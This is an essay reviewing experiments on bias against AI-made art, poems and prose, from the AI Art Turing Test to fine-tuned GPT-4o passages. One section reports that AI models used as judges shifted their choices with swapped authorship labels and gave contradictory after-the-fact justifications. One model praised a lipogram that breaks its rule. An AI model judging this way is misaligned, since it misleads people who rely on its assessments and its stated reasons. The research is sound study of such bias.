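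Some of these faults count against a picture more than others. Mismatched eyes are a flaw in any portrait that aims at realism. White paint over dark is impossible in a real watercolour, but nobody would object to it in a picture presented as digital art, so it shows that the watercolour is fake, not that it looks bad.

The experts also mistook about a fifth of the human works for AI. In a picture of a moonlit bedroom, they noticed that the shadow of a window latch didn't line up with the latch, and took this as a sign of AI. When they learned that a person had painted it, they attributed the mismatch to carelessness. Many of them were frustrated by errors of this sort.

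The blogger Coagulopath, who called several of Alexander's AI pictures "slop", got 44 of the 50 right and wrote up the reasons from memory. Some are easy to confirm, such as a cherub with two thumbs on its right hand. In the riverside café, the most popular picture, some of the chairs and tables overlap or stand inside one another. But Coagulopath also judged a river scene to be AI because of "numerous mistakes in the reflections", though Charles-François Daubigny painted it in 1863. SHL0MS's critics had complained about Monet's reflections too.

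Training in art doesn't always help people tell human paintings from AI ones. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six human portraits and figure paintings, each beside a version made with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. People picked out the AI version 55% of the time on average. In two of the six pairs, most people (60% and 67%) mistook the human painting for the AI one. Of three groups with different amounts of art education, only the group with some art background did better than chance.

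### Unlabelled pictures in other experiments

Alexander's respondents knew that about half the pictures were AI-generated. Two experiments avoided this problem by not mentioning AI until people had said what they liked, but their results conflict.

In the earlier study, Andrew Samo and Scott Highhouse asked people to rate a series of pictures on a long list of feelings and impressions. Bowling Green State University's *Machine learning* (2023) reports that participants liked the human works more. The ratings differed mostly on attraction, amusement, nostalgia and self-reflection. When asked afterwards which pictures were AI-generated, participants were right only 50 to 60% of the time and had little confidence in their guesses. They also couldn't explain their preference. Samo suggested that they might have unconsciously registered small oddities.

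This is good evidence for the critics, but the pictures came from early generators, and Samo himself thought newer models might change the result.

van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, found the reverse. They paired 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with pictures that DALL-E 2 had generated in the same artists' styles. They asked 127 students at an Australian university which picture in each pair they liked more, and the students chose the AI one more often. The effect size was 0.48, which means that the average student's preference was above an even split by about half the typical spread between students. Another 137 students, told that one picture in each pair was AI-generated, could pick it out slightly more often than chance.

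The AI pictures that the first group liked most tended to be the easiest for the second group to identify (a correlation of 0.42), so the features that people recognised as AI were often not flaws. The researchers found that brightness, contrast and visual complexity did not explain the connection. The correlation also weakens the argument from the AI Art Turing Test that critics who are good at spotting AI must be seeing what is wrong with it, since they may be noticing something that other people enjoy.

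The students saw each picture at only 200 by 200 pixels, though. At that size, it would be hard to see the details that Ilzo objected to in the gateway, or most of the details of hair and eyes that the experts objected to. The choice of pictures may also have mattered, because the researchers avoided the artists' famous works, while a generator asked for a garden in the style of Monet will probably produce something close to what people already like about Monet. Students could have preferred the generated garden because it looked more like a typical Monet than his minor works do.

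Samo and Highhouse also measured whether pictures made people feel nostalgic or reflective, and a picture can win a quick choice between two thumbnails without doing either. A smaller study by Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, found that 46 Polish master's students rated AI pictures about as highly as human ones. However, they rated only four pictures, including *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, the Colorado prizewinner.

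### The kitsch reply

Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and culture, didn't dispute that people preferred the AI pictures, but he thought the preference showed poor taste. In his view, developers design the models to please, so the images are almost bound to be kitsch, by which he means comforting, straightforward and flattering art. He called the riverside café "art for a dentist's office" and contrasted it with the tension of Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night*.

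Read also said that Alexander had made the test unfair by choosing the AI pictures that looked most like human art and the human art that looked most like AI. Most of the human works were paintings, which people saw only as compressed image files. The Ingres painting that 60% of people took for AI hangs in the Louvre and measures about 12 feet by 16. In Read's view, a painting's size and surface are part of its meaning, so the test compared AI images with poor reproductions. That objection would not apply to the human digital art in the test, which was made for a screen.

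The votes, 642 for the café and 41 for the Gauguin, fit his account of popular taste fairly well. A critic can accept those numbers and still hold that the Gauguin is better, because a poll of favourites mainly measures what people enjoy, and they don't always enjoy perceptible merit at first sight. Alexander suspected snobbery, writing that people tend to venerate what is prestigious and dismiss what is new or easy to get, largely regardless of the picture itself.

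Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, takes Read's argument further. He describes art as a project in which each work gets its meaning from the situation that produced it and from the works around it. A quiz made of image files removes both. His argument gives critics a reason based on history and context to rank the Gauguin above the café, but someone who said the AI picture looked bad was making a different complaint.

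Read's own claim is about how the pictures look. He wrote that it seemed easy to pick out the works by esteemed human artists and much harder to say who or what had made the rest, because so much of it was bad. He also judged that none of the pictures by Galler and Wise was good. But he hadn't taken the test, because he had already seen too much of the answer key. To find out whether critics can see kitsch in the AI pictures or only infer it from knowing their origin, someone would have to ask them to sort the kitsch from the good art before they saw the answers.

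## Identical pictures labelled as human-made or AI-made

In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 80 AI-generated pictures to 60 students at a Chinese university, none of whom studied art. Scott Alexander's readers had to guess where each picture came from, but these students were given a label for every picture. Forty pictures were labelled "Created by AI", and the other 40 were falsely credited to invented artists, with labels such as "Painted by Sabrika". The students rated each picture from 1 to 9 for creativity, aesthetic value, refinement and how much they liked it.

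The students rated the pictures labelled as human-made higher on all four scales. The researchers report effect sizes of 0.63 for creativity, 0.73 for liking, 0.81 for refinement and 0.92 for aesthetic value. This kind of effect size, usually written d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The published figures appear to come from a formula for two separate groups, but the same students rated both sets of pictures. The standard formula for that design gives 0.44 to 0.65, which is still a considerable effect for a label alone.

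Each picture kept the same label for every student, so the "human" set might have contained better pictures. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked 62 people to rate the pictures without labels. The two sets received almost the same ratings, with the "AI" pictures very slightly higher (5.50 against 5.45 for liking). The labels therefore probably caused most of the difference in the students' ratings, though shuffling them for each student would have been safer.

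The researchers also calculated a bias index for each student. Students with a more positive attitude to AI had a lower index on all four scales. The researchers didn't ask about moral opposition to AI, and several other beliefs could produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that moral opposition makes people mark AI pictures down.

### Larger effects on meaning and price than on looks

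*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled the results of many similar experiments to estimate the general size of the label effect, which a study of a few dozen students can't show. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people perceived a picture's visual features, such as its colours (six studies), and on enjoyment, beauty and emotion (27 studies). The effect on meaning, which includes how profound, creative or skilful people found the work, was moderate (26 studies).

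Two experiments show this pattern in more detail. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 149 people 30 AI-generated pictures and shuffled the labels for each person. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran a similar experiment with 119 people and 28 pictures. The table gives the advantage of the human label as an effect size.

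| What people rated | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | – | 0.21 |
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | – |
| Profundity | 0.47 | – |
| Skill | – | 0.48 |
| Price or worth | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The label made the most difference to questions partly about achievement, where a picture's origin may fairly matter. But pictures were also rated slightly brighter when labelled as human-made. Who made a picture can't change its brightness, so this difference is a distortion of the kind a halo effect would produce.

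That distortion doesn't seem robust, though. In Horton and colleagues' second experiment, each person saw only AI-labelled pictures or only unlabelled ones, and the differences in colourfulness and complexity were no longer significant, while those in skill and price remained. Zhang's students fit this pattern less well, because the largest gap in their ratings was for aesthetic value.

The effect also varies widely between studies. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that de Rooij found a stronger bias among older people, and in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. The bias was weaker for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract ones in judgments of meaning, but stronger in emotional response. Given the age and setting differences, students with an average age of 21 in a laboratory should have been among the least biased viewers, yet Zhang and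 colleagues found a sizeable effect in that group. De Rooij suggests that the age difference may reflect a generational shift, but people may instead become more suspicious of machine-made art as they get older.

De Rooij also told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, when artists mostly use it as a material. Such experiments could overstate how people would react in a gallery. In one of Horton and colleagues' experiments, viewers valued works described as collaborations between a person and an AI more than works by AI alone, though less than works by a person.

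### Effort

A viewer can believe that nobody was wronged and still rate a generated picture lower because it took only seconds to make. Kruger and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people use effort as a shortcut for judging quality, which is known as the effort heuristic. Bellaiche and colleagues note that it applies to things as different as poems, paintings and suits of armour. The shortcut is often sensible, since careful work tends to be better, but it can mislead when people can see the finished object for themselves. A lower rating given for this reason reflects a belief about achievement rather than an ethical objection.

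Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with a fictional AI model called SuperPainter. They told another 60 students that it had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students then rated pictures labelled as the work of human artists, SuperPainter or an ordinary AI. They thought the humans had put in the most effort and the ordinary AI the least, and their ratings for creativity, aesthetic value and refinement followed the same order. But they didn't like SuperPainter's pictures any more than the ordinary AI's.

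The students had also heard that SuperPainter was an enhanced model with a huge budget, which weakens this result as support for the effort explanation. They could have expected better pictures from it however long it took. A cleaner experiment would describe one model and vary only how long it was said to take.

In a second experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues asked 148 people how much effort they thought each picture had taken, and whether it moved them or suggested a story. Ratings on all of these questions were higher when a picture was labelled human-made. After the researchers controlled for these ratings, people no longer liked pictures labelled human-made more overall. They liked those labelled AI-made slightly more, except among the pictures they thought had taken the most effort. Beliefs about effort and feeling may therefore explain why the label matters. But the same people gave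 all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who already disliked a picture might well have given it a low score for effort too.

### Creativity as something only people have

Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, ran four experiments with 1,708 people. Participants found the same work less creative, and felt less awe, when it was labelled as AI-made. The researchers attributed this to a different belief, that creativity is uniquely human, and the effect was stronger among people who held that belief. In the third experiment, which used paintings, those people accounted for the whole difference, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023).

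Millet and colleagues think these viewers were defending a threatened belief about humanity. That would be motivated reasoning, but the motive would have nothing to do with consent or pay. A person could hold that belief without objecting to how AI companies behave.

A simpler reading is that the ratings followed from what viewers believed about creativity, not from a defensive motive. Someone who sincerely believes that only people can be creative has to give a machine's picture a low mark for creativity. To test for a defensive motive, researchers would need to make AI seem more threatening and see whether ratings fell.

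### Threats to artists' jobs

In their third study, Zhang and colleagues told 120 students that an illustration company was thinking of buying an AI model. Half read that the model would assist the company's artists and lighten their workload. The other half read that the company wanted to replace its artists and would consider cutting their numbers if the model did well. All the students then looked at 40 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair labelled as an employee's work and the other as AI-made. For each pair, they chose which picture was more creative, more aesthetic and more refined, and which they preferred.

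Students who had read about replacement chose the AI-labelled pictures less often on every question. The effects were large, ranging from 0.48 when students chose the more aesthetic picture to 1.26 when they chose the one they preferred. Replacement is the closest to an ethical objection of the explanations tested in these studies, because it concerns artists' lost work.

The students believed their choices would help decide whether a company got rid of its artists, so a student could have voted for the artists while privately thinking the AI's picture was better. The results fit this explanation somewhat, since the story influenced which picture students preferred much more than which they called more aesthetic, and a preference is easier to use as a vote.

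The comparison group had also heard good news about AI, so part of the difference may come from reassurance rather than threat. It is also unclear whose jobs the students had in mind. To check that the story had worked, the researchers asked the students how likely AI was to replace humans and how much this worried them. A student who answered "very much" might have been worried about the illustrators or about their own career, and only the first is a moral concern.

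Even the students who thought AI would make artists' lives easier chose the human-labelled pictures more often, so the threat to jobs can't explain their bias.

### What attitude scales measure

The questionnaire in Zhang and colleagues' first study contained 12 general statements, such as "AI will make this world a better place". An illustrator who expects AI to find new medicines could agree with that statement and still regard the training of image generators as theft. Someone else might disagree because they have never found chatbots useful. A single score would also fail to show the mixed views of the undecided creative workers in Adobe's survey.

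A low score can also come from expecting AI to make poor pictures, without any wish to find fault with them.

Bellaiche and colleagues used a longer questionnaire that scores positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. The label effect was no larger among people with high negative scores, whether the measure was liking, beauty, profundity or worth. It should have been larger if hostility to AI were driving it. People with higher positive scores favoured the human label less, most reliably for profundity and worth.

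For a person of average enthusiasm for AI, the human label added about 0.24 points to liking on a five-point scale. Each extra point of enthusiasm reduced that advantage by about 0.02 points. The advantage would therefore disappear roughly 12 points above the average enthusiasm score, and people above that level would prefer pictures labelled as AI-made. Attitude may therefore predict the bias index because enthusiasts rate AI-labelled pictures generously, even if objectors don't rate them harshly. Horton and colleagues, however, found that people devalued AI-labelled art whatever their overall feelings about AI.

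In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) asked 201 British adults how much they liked 40 unlabelled pictures and how likely each was to be AI-generated. On average, participants gave the AI pictures a liking score of 59 and the human-made ones 47, although the researchers had not matched the two sets for quality. Yet the more strongly people believed that a picture was AI-generated, the less they liked it. As in the AI Art Turing Test, people could have disliked a picture first and then decided it was AI-generated.

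This penalty was smaller among people with positive attitudes to technology and larger among those who saw creativity as an important part of who they are. The latter may have more at stake, or they may care more about who made a picture. Grassini and Koivisto suggest that disputes over copyrighted training images could also contribute, but their scale measured attitudes to media and technology in general, which have even less to do with the ethics of training than attitudes to AI do.

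If people simply disliked AI, they ought to mark down more than its pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave 102 students 60 suggested uses for ten materials, such as preserving fresh flowers in clear resin. Some students saw the suggestions labelled as human or AI ideas. The label made no detectable difference to how novel or useful they found them. The evidence that it truly had no effect is fairly good for usefulness and weak for novelty. The researchers infer that people judge art subjectively and scientific ideas by more objective standards, but they had changed the material from pictures to short texts as well as changing the questions. (Labels do affect ratings of poems and stories.)

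The result is evidence against a blanket hostility to AI, but not against ethical objections on behalf of artists, because someone who thinks image generators were built on stolen paintings has no particular reason to give an idea about resin a lower rating.

### Marking human work up or AI work down

A positive bias index can come from marking AI work down, marking human work up, or both.

Horton and colleagues found clear evidence that people mark up art labelled as human-made. They showed 405 people two paintings in a similar style. When the second painting had a human label, people rated its looks more highly if the first was labelled as AI-made than if both were labelled as human-made. The second painting and its label were the same in both cases, so the contrast with AI must have raised its rating. The researchers found the same effect on creativity ratings in a further experiment with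 789 people.

This premium for human work is older than generative AI. *Human-made vs. AI-generated* (2026) describes a "handmade effect", in which shoppers value products they believe are handmade more than machine-made products of the same quality. Shoppers can pay more for a hand-knitted jumper without having any ethical objection to knitting machines.

AI-labelled work probably gets marked down as well. In one experiment, Horton and colleagues gave each person only one kind of label or none. People thought the AI-labelled pictures less skilful and less expensive than the unlabelled ones. But people in an earlier test thought most of the pictures looked human-made, so viewers who saw no label probably assumed a person had made them. If so, the unlabelled ratings already included some of the premium for human work. The same problem affects de Rooij's pooled results, which combine comparisons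 with a human label and with no label.

Researchers can also have people rate a picture before and after they learn its origin. *Beauty Is Human* cites an experiment in which people lowered their rating of an image after learning that AI had made it. In Jia, Zhang and Li (2026), *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift in AI-Generated Visual Information Systems*, 92 people rated four AI-generated pictures blind and then again with labels. Ratings rose for the two pictures labelled as human-made and fell for the two labelled as AI-made. The labels seem to have shifted the same viewers' ratings in both directions, but the same two pictures always had the human label, and people might have liked them more on a second viewing anyway. Viewers may also guess the experiment's purpose when a label appears beside a picture they have just rated.

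An ethical objection to AI should lower the rating of a generated picture even when there is no human picture to compare it with. If human work has an advantage only in side-by-side comparisons, that looks more like fondness for human work than objection to AI. The test is imperfect, since people who are angry on artists' behalf could express their anger by praising the artists. The distinction still matters, because a viewer who is too kind to the human picture may be judging the AI one fairly.

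### Quick and slow judgments

In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the label changes viewers' first impressions or only their considered judgments. They used AI-generated pictures that people in an earlier test couldn't reliably tell from human paintings, and labelled each one as human-made for some viewers and AI-made for others.

In the main experiment, 126 students saw the label before each picture and then rated how much they liked the picture from 1 to 7. Half saw each picture for half a second while holding a four-digit number in memory, and had 2.5 seconds to rate it by intuition. The other half looked at each picture for at least five seconds and were told to consider its intended meaning and deeper significance before rating it.

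The quick group rated the human-labelled pictures only 0.11 points higher than the AI-labelled ones, while the slow group rated them 0.45 points higher. The extra time lowered ratings under both labels, but by more for the AI-labelled pictures (0.48 points) than for the human-labelled ones (0.15).

Motivated reasoning could explain this, because half a second is too short to search for faults. With more time, a viewer who disapproves of AI can look for faults such as a badly drawn hand.

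Interpreting a picture also takes time, and it needs no hostile motive. A viewer who sees a painting of an empty chair may wonder who has left and why the artist chose to show it. The question makes less sense if the viewer thinks nobody chose anything. Wang and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which the AI label undermines the assumption that somebody meant something by the picture. But they told only the slow group to think about intended meaning, which made a result that fits this explanation more likely. A group with plenty of time and no such instruction would have shown whether time alone widens the gap.

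Their next experiment gives some support to interpretation as the explanation. Another 127 people looked at pictures for at least five seconds, and just over half of them also read a caption of about 30 words. One caption described a figure alone in a snowy forest and suggested that the muted greys "may evoke stillness or longing". The captions, drafted by GPT-4, were the same under both labels and never mentioned a maker. The human label raised liking by 0.40 points without captions but by only 0.12 with them.

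A caption about snow doesn't address complaints about consent or lost work. If those complaints had caused the low ratings, it is hard to see why the captions removed more than two-thirds of the gap. A defender of the motivated account could reply that people stop giving low ratings when they run out of respectable reasons for them, and that the caption removed one of the best reasons, that the picture means nothing. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing which viewers objected to AI on moral grounds, and whether extra time made those viewers harsher than the rest, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask viewers about their objections. They accept that ethical objections can be legitimate, and say they were studying how people judge art when nobody has raised the controversy.

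Two other findings fit the interpretive account. In their fourth study, Zhang and colleagues told some of their 85 students to concentrate on a picture's story and emotions and others on its technique, but the two groups reported the same focus. Across both groups, students said they paid more attention to emotional expression when a picture had a human label, and they also rated those pictures higher. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a picture that moves people will draw their attention to its emotions whatever its label. Still, it makes sense that people would look harder for emotion in a picture when they think a person expressed it.

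The other finding comes from a study described in the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025). The larger AI's supposed role in a collaboration, the less deep, authentic and attractive people found the result, but the more original they thought it. Viewers who only wanted to condemn AI would have no reason to rate the work as more original.

Interpretation doesn't fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. They also asked whether each picture had made a pleasant first impression, and captions made little difference to the label's effect on those answers. The human label raised this rating by 0.24 points without a caption and 0.19 with one.

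## Poems and prose under true, false and missing labels

*Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau, tells the same trivial story 99 times. A man gets on a bus, argues with another passenger and later gets advice from a friend about his clothes. Queneau retells it as a dream, a sonnet, a stream of abuse and so on. The events hardly change, so a reader can compare the style of two versions.

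Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of Queneau's exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They gave the model the plainest telling of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and used whatever it returned. They asked 556 people which of the two passages better matched the style. Some people saw no labels, some saw true labels, and the rest saw swapped labels that credited GPT-4's passage to Queneau and Queneau's to GPT-4. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

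| Share of choices that went to GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they saw no labels. True labels eliminated that preference, and swapped labels increased it. The gap in preference between true and swapped labels, or the label effect, means that labels determined about one choice in seven. The AI models showed no preference without labels, but their label effect was two and a half times as large.

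These results are harder to excuse than a low mark for creativity would be, because the researchers asked only which passage better matched, say, Cockney, and the effort behind a passage doesn't affect how well it matches.

People had one good reason to follow the labels, which credited one passage to a published author ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)") and the other to a model ("AI-generated, written by GPT-4"). A published author can usually be expected to win a contest of style. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored") only on the AI judges, and found much the same effect. The 13.7 points may therefore partly reflect respect for a named author. People also decided faster with labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, which suggests that some used the label as a shortcut.

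### The same feature as a merit and as a fault

The researchers asked the AI judges, but not the human ones, to explain their choices. In the Cockney exercise, Wright spells out the accent ("ain't ve most funniest look'n' geezer"), while GPT-4 mostly adds slang such as "bloke" and "knickers in a twist". The models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with the labels swapped. With true labels, Mistral Medium 3 called GPT-4's version "standard English with occasional slang", and Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Wright with a "deep commitment" to the accent. With the labels swapped, Mistral Medium 3 called GPT-4's version "more natural and less forced", and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's "nearly incomprehensible".

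GPT-4o Mini also praised Queneau's science fiction version, which has a Martian, a flying saucer and invented words, as imaginative under its true label. Under the AI label, the same model still called the passage "creative and humorous" but rejected it as too absurd for the genre.

A judge with consistent standards can still give AI work a lower score. Someone might dislike heavy phonetic spelling wherever it appears and also deduct a mark because no person wrote the passage. The deduction is debatable, but the spelling would still be a real reason for the rest of the score. If a judge praises the spelling when the passage appears under one name and criticises it when the name changes, the spelling can't have decided the verdict. The judge reached the verdict some other way and then used the spelling to support it. Motivated criticism also works this way, but the reversal alone doesn't show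 that the judge wanted a negative verdict.

Readers can fairly judge some literary qualities differently depending on the author. Light slang might be restraint in a writer who could have done more, and inability in a machine. But the author makes no difference to whether a text keeps a rule that anyone can check. One exercise is a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". Wright's version keeps the rule and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs when it had its true label, and in 64% when it was labelled as Queneau's. GPT-4o Mini praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e' throughout the narrative".

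There is no sign that a human label made people overlook the mistakes. Twelve out of 31 chose the failed lipogram under its true label, compared with 6 out of 33 when they thought Queneau had written it. With so few people, the drop may be due to chance.

To measure how common the reversals were, Haverals and Martin had 14 models compare passages written by each of the 14 with Queneau's. This produced 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same model discussed the same two passages once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in about a third of the pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the passages kept to a formal rule, that argument favoured a different passage after the swap 30% of the time. For arguments about clarity, the figure was only 9%, perhaps because a confusing passage is confusing under either label.

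Some of this switching is noise, since models don't always repeat their choices even when nothing has changed. But noise would produce switches in both directions equally, and between 85% and 97% of the switches, depending on the criterion, favoured whichever passage had the human label. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations show how they justified their verdicts, not how they reached them.

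We don't know whether the 556 people would have switched standards in the same way, because they gave no reasons. The people who attacked the Monet gave many reasons, but nobody asked them to judge it again with the correct label.

### Judges with no jobs to lose

The labels affected the judgments of all 13 AI models in the first study more than those of people, even though AI models have no commissions to lose or colleagues to defend. Changing the labels to "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" made little difference.

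Haverals and Martin suggest two causes, neither of which they tested directly. The first is the text that models learn from. If mentions of AI writing in that text tend to come with criticism, the AI label will make critical words more likely. The second is that companies then train the models on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to defer to people and repeat the attitudes it expects a user to hold.

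If either explanation is right, a judge with no stake in the outcome can still mark down AI writing and change its standards to do so. So when a human critic praises a feature in a novelist and faults it in a chatbot, the inconsistency alone doesn't show that the critic is angry about training data or afraid for their income. They may just have picked up the idea that machine writing is bad.

Language models also mark down AI work, but this doesn't rule out anger or fear as a cause of human critics' prejudice. The models learned from human writing, and some of the writers may have been angry or afraid, so we can learn little from the models' copied prejudice about why people held it. Testing a model trained only on text from before 2022, when the dispute over image generators grew, would help. If that model also marked down AI work, older ideas about cold, unfeeling machines would explain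 the prejudice better than anything artists have said since.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of experiments on labelled writing, 16 in all, with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, they told some readers that an AI model had written a piece and others that "a participant in a prior study" had, which avoided the problem of Queneau's famous name. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier report by the same team, found no meaningful effect on short stories, so either the penalty is small enough for a study to miss or it has grown.

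Much of the project was a search for something that would make the penalty shrink. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *Supplemental Material for The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, describe the attempts:

- They varied the writing, with first-person and third-person narrators, poems and prose, and human, animal, alien and robot characters. Stories about aliens suffered a smaller penalty in one experiment, but the follow-up didn't confirm it.
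- They had people read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities first. It made no detectable difference.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. In one experiment this made the penalty worse, and in two repeats it did nothing.
- They told people that a person had written the piece with AI's help. Readers marked it down about as much as a piece by AI alone.

Berg summarised that "nothing reliably reduced the bias". The result for collaborations differs from that of Horton and colleagues, who found that viewers valued pictures made by a person and an AI together more than pictures by an AI alone. Perhaps readers think the AI did the writing for the person, while viewers see it as a tool the artist used.

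In another experiment, researchers asked some people to judge a piece as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. If readers were only taking off marks for the lack of an artist, the penalty should have been smaller in the second group, but the researchers found no significant difference.

They also ran an experiment close to a controlled version of the Monet post. They took five short stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022 and gave 1,572 people one each to read. Readers who thought an AI had written their story rated its appeal 0.39 points lower than readers who thought a person had. The penalty therefore doesn't depend on the writing being poor or AI-generated.

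Authenticity was the best explanation the team found. In every experiment that measured it, readers thought the AI-labelled piece less authentic, and this accounted statistically for their lower ratings. In the two experiments that tested whether readers felt AI threatened their identity, that feeling did not account for the lower ratings, which counts against the idea that readers were defending humanity's special status. But a reader might call a story about grief inauthentic because nobody grieved, or because the model had learned to write it from other people's books, and only the second reason is an ethical objection. The team did not include moral disapproval among the explanations it compared.

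None of these experiments tested whether AI writes well, as Raj pointed out in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

### Poems that readers liked better

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published two experiments comparing poems by ten well-known poets with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model. They used the first five imitations it produced of each poet, regardless of quality. In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* The participants did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart.

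For the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky wrote five of the poems, and ChatGPT wrote the other five in the styles of other poets. One group was told that each poem was by a named poet, and another that each was by an AI program. A third group was told nothing about the authors and, after rating each poem, guessed whether a person or an AI had written it.

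Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the ratings in *Beauty Is Human*, alongside the votes from the AI Art Turing Test. On the question of how good each poem was, the group without labels gave the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human poems 4.18, a lead of 1.12 points. Between the other two groups, the poet's name raised the rating of the same poems by 0.81 points over the AI label. If the two effects simply add up, AI poems with true labels would still have come out about 0.3 points ahead of human poems with true labels. In this experiment, the label hid most of a real preference for the AI poems. (As with Queneau, some of the 0.81 may be respect for a famous name.)

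The reanalysis also found that with each extra point readers gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person had written it. This was equally true of the human and AI poems. Because the AI poems had higher ratings, anyone who took quality as a sign of a human author would be wrong more often than right. Readers called the AI poems human 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the human poems.

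Readers who thought a human had written a poem rated it 0.89 points higher than readers who did not, a difference about as large as the effect of the labels in the other groups. This fits the idea that readers' own suspicions about authorship can affect their ratings as a label does. These readers rated each poem before guessing who wrote it, so they could not have been adjusting the rating to match an answer they had already given. But the consent form had told them that the study was about authorship, so they may have been wondering who wrote each poem as they read it.

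### What an expert found in the same poems

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, replied that the poems were easy to tell apart and that the imitations were terrible. Davis went through all 50 AI poems. One copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. All but two of the other 49 steadily alternated stressed and unstressed syllables, and nearly all were in four-line stanzas with the simplest rhyme schemes. An imitation of Allen Ginsberg, whose own verse is famously loose, rhymed "hope" with a line about helping us "to cope and to cope".

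Some of these faults are as easy to check as the two-thumbed cherub in the AI Art Turing Test. Davis turned the formal habits into a rule that labels a poem as AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the time on Porter and Machery's poems, while readers in their study did no better than guessing. Critics who say that ChatGPT's poems all sound the same are therefore describing a real pattern.

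Regular rhyme isn't a fault in itself, and five of the human poems that the rule misclassifies are Shakespeare sonnets. Davis's harsher claim, that the AI poems contain hardly an original thought or phrase, is a judgment of taste, and Davis made it knowing which poems were which. It may well be correct, but labels seem to affect judgments of this kind, so a blind panel of poets would have been better evidence.

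Davis and the original researchers agree that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Readers often complained that a human poem "doesn't make sense", and 90% of them read poetry no more than a few times a year. Davis concedes that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be reasonable, and suspects that Longfellow or Kipling would have done better against ChatGPT than Eliot did.

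Readers disappointed critics in this way long before AI. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without naming the poets. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students praised a sentimental ballad by an army chaplain and were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell thought most of them would have revered the sonnet if they had known it was Donne's. Similarly, the people who rated Porter and Machery's human poems higher under the poets' names may have been deferring to those names rather than reading any better.

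### Writers judging prose before and after fine-tuning

If trained writers are better at spotting bad AI prose, their opinion should improve when the prose does. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prizewinning authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models received the same instructions, including 20 samples of the author's work. The writers then compared human and AI passages blind, never judging their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers.

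The writers strongly preferred the human passages. The published odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage in roughly a quarter of comparisons. The general readers chose the AI passage slightly more than half the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, one of the models, giving each one further training on the complete works of a different living author. They left out the passages that the writers had been imitating. This time the writers chose the AI passage in 58% of comparisons for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. General readers chose it in 70% for quality and 80% for style.

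These writers had careers at stake, and some of the human passages were by their classmates. Yet their verdict on AI prose changed after the fine-tuning, which should not have happened if their dislike had been a fixed prejudice. They also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, as we would expect if they were responding to the text itself.

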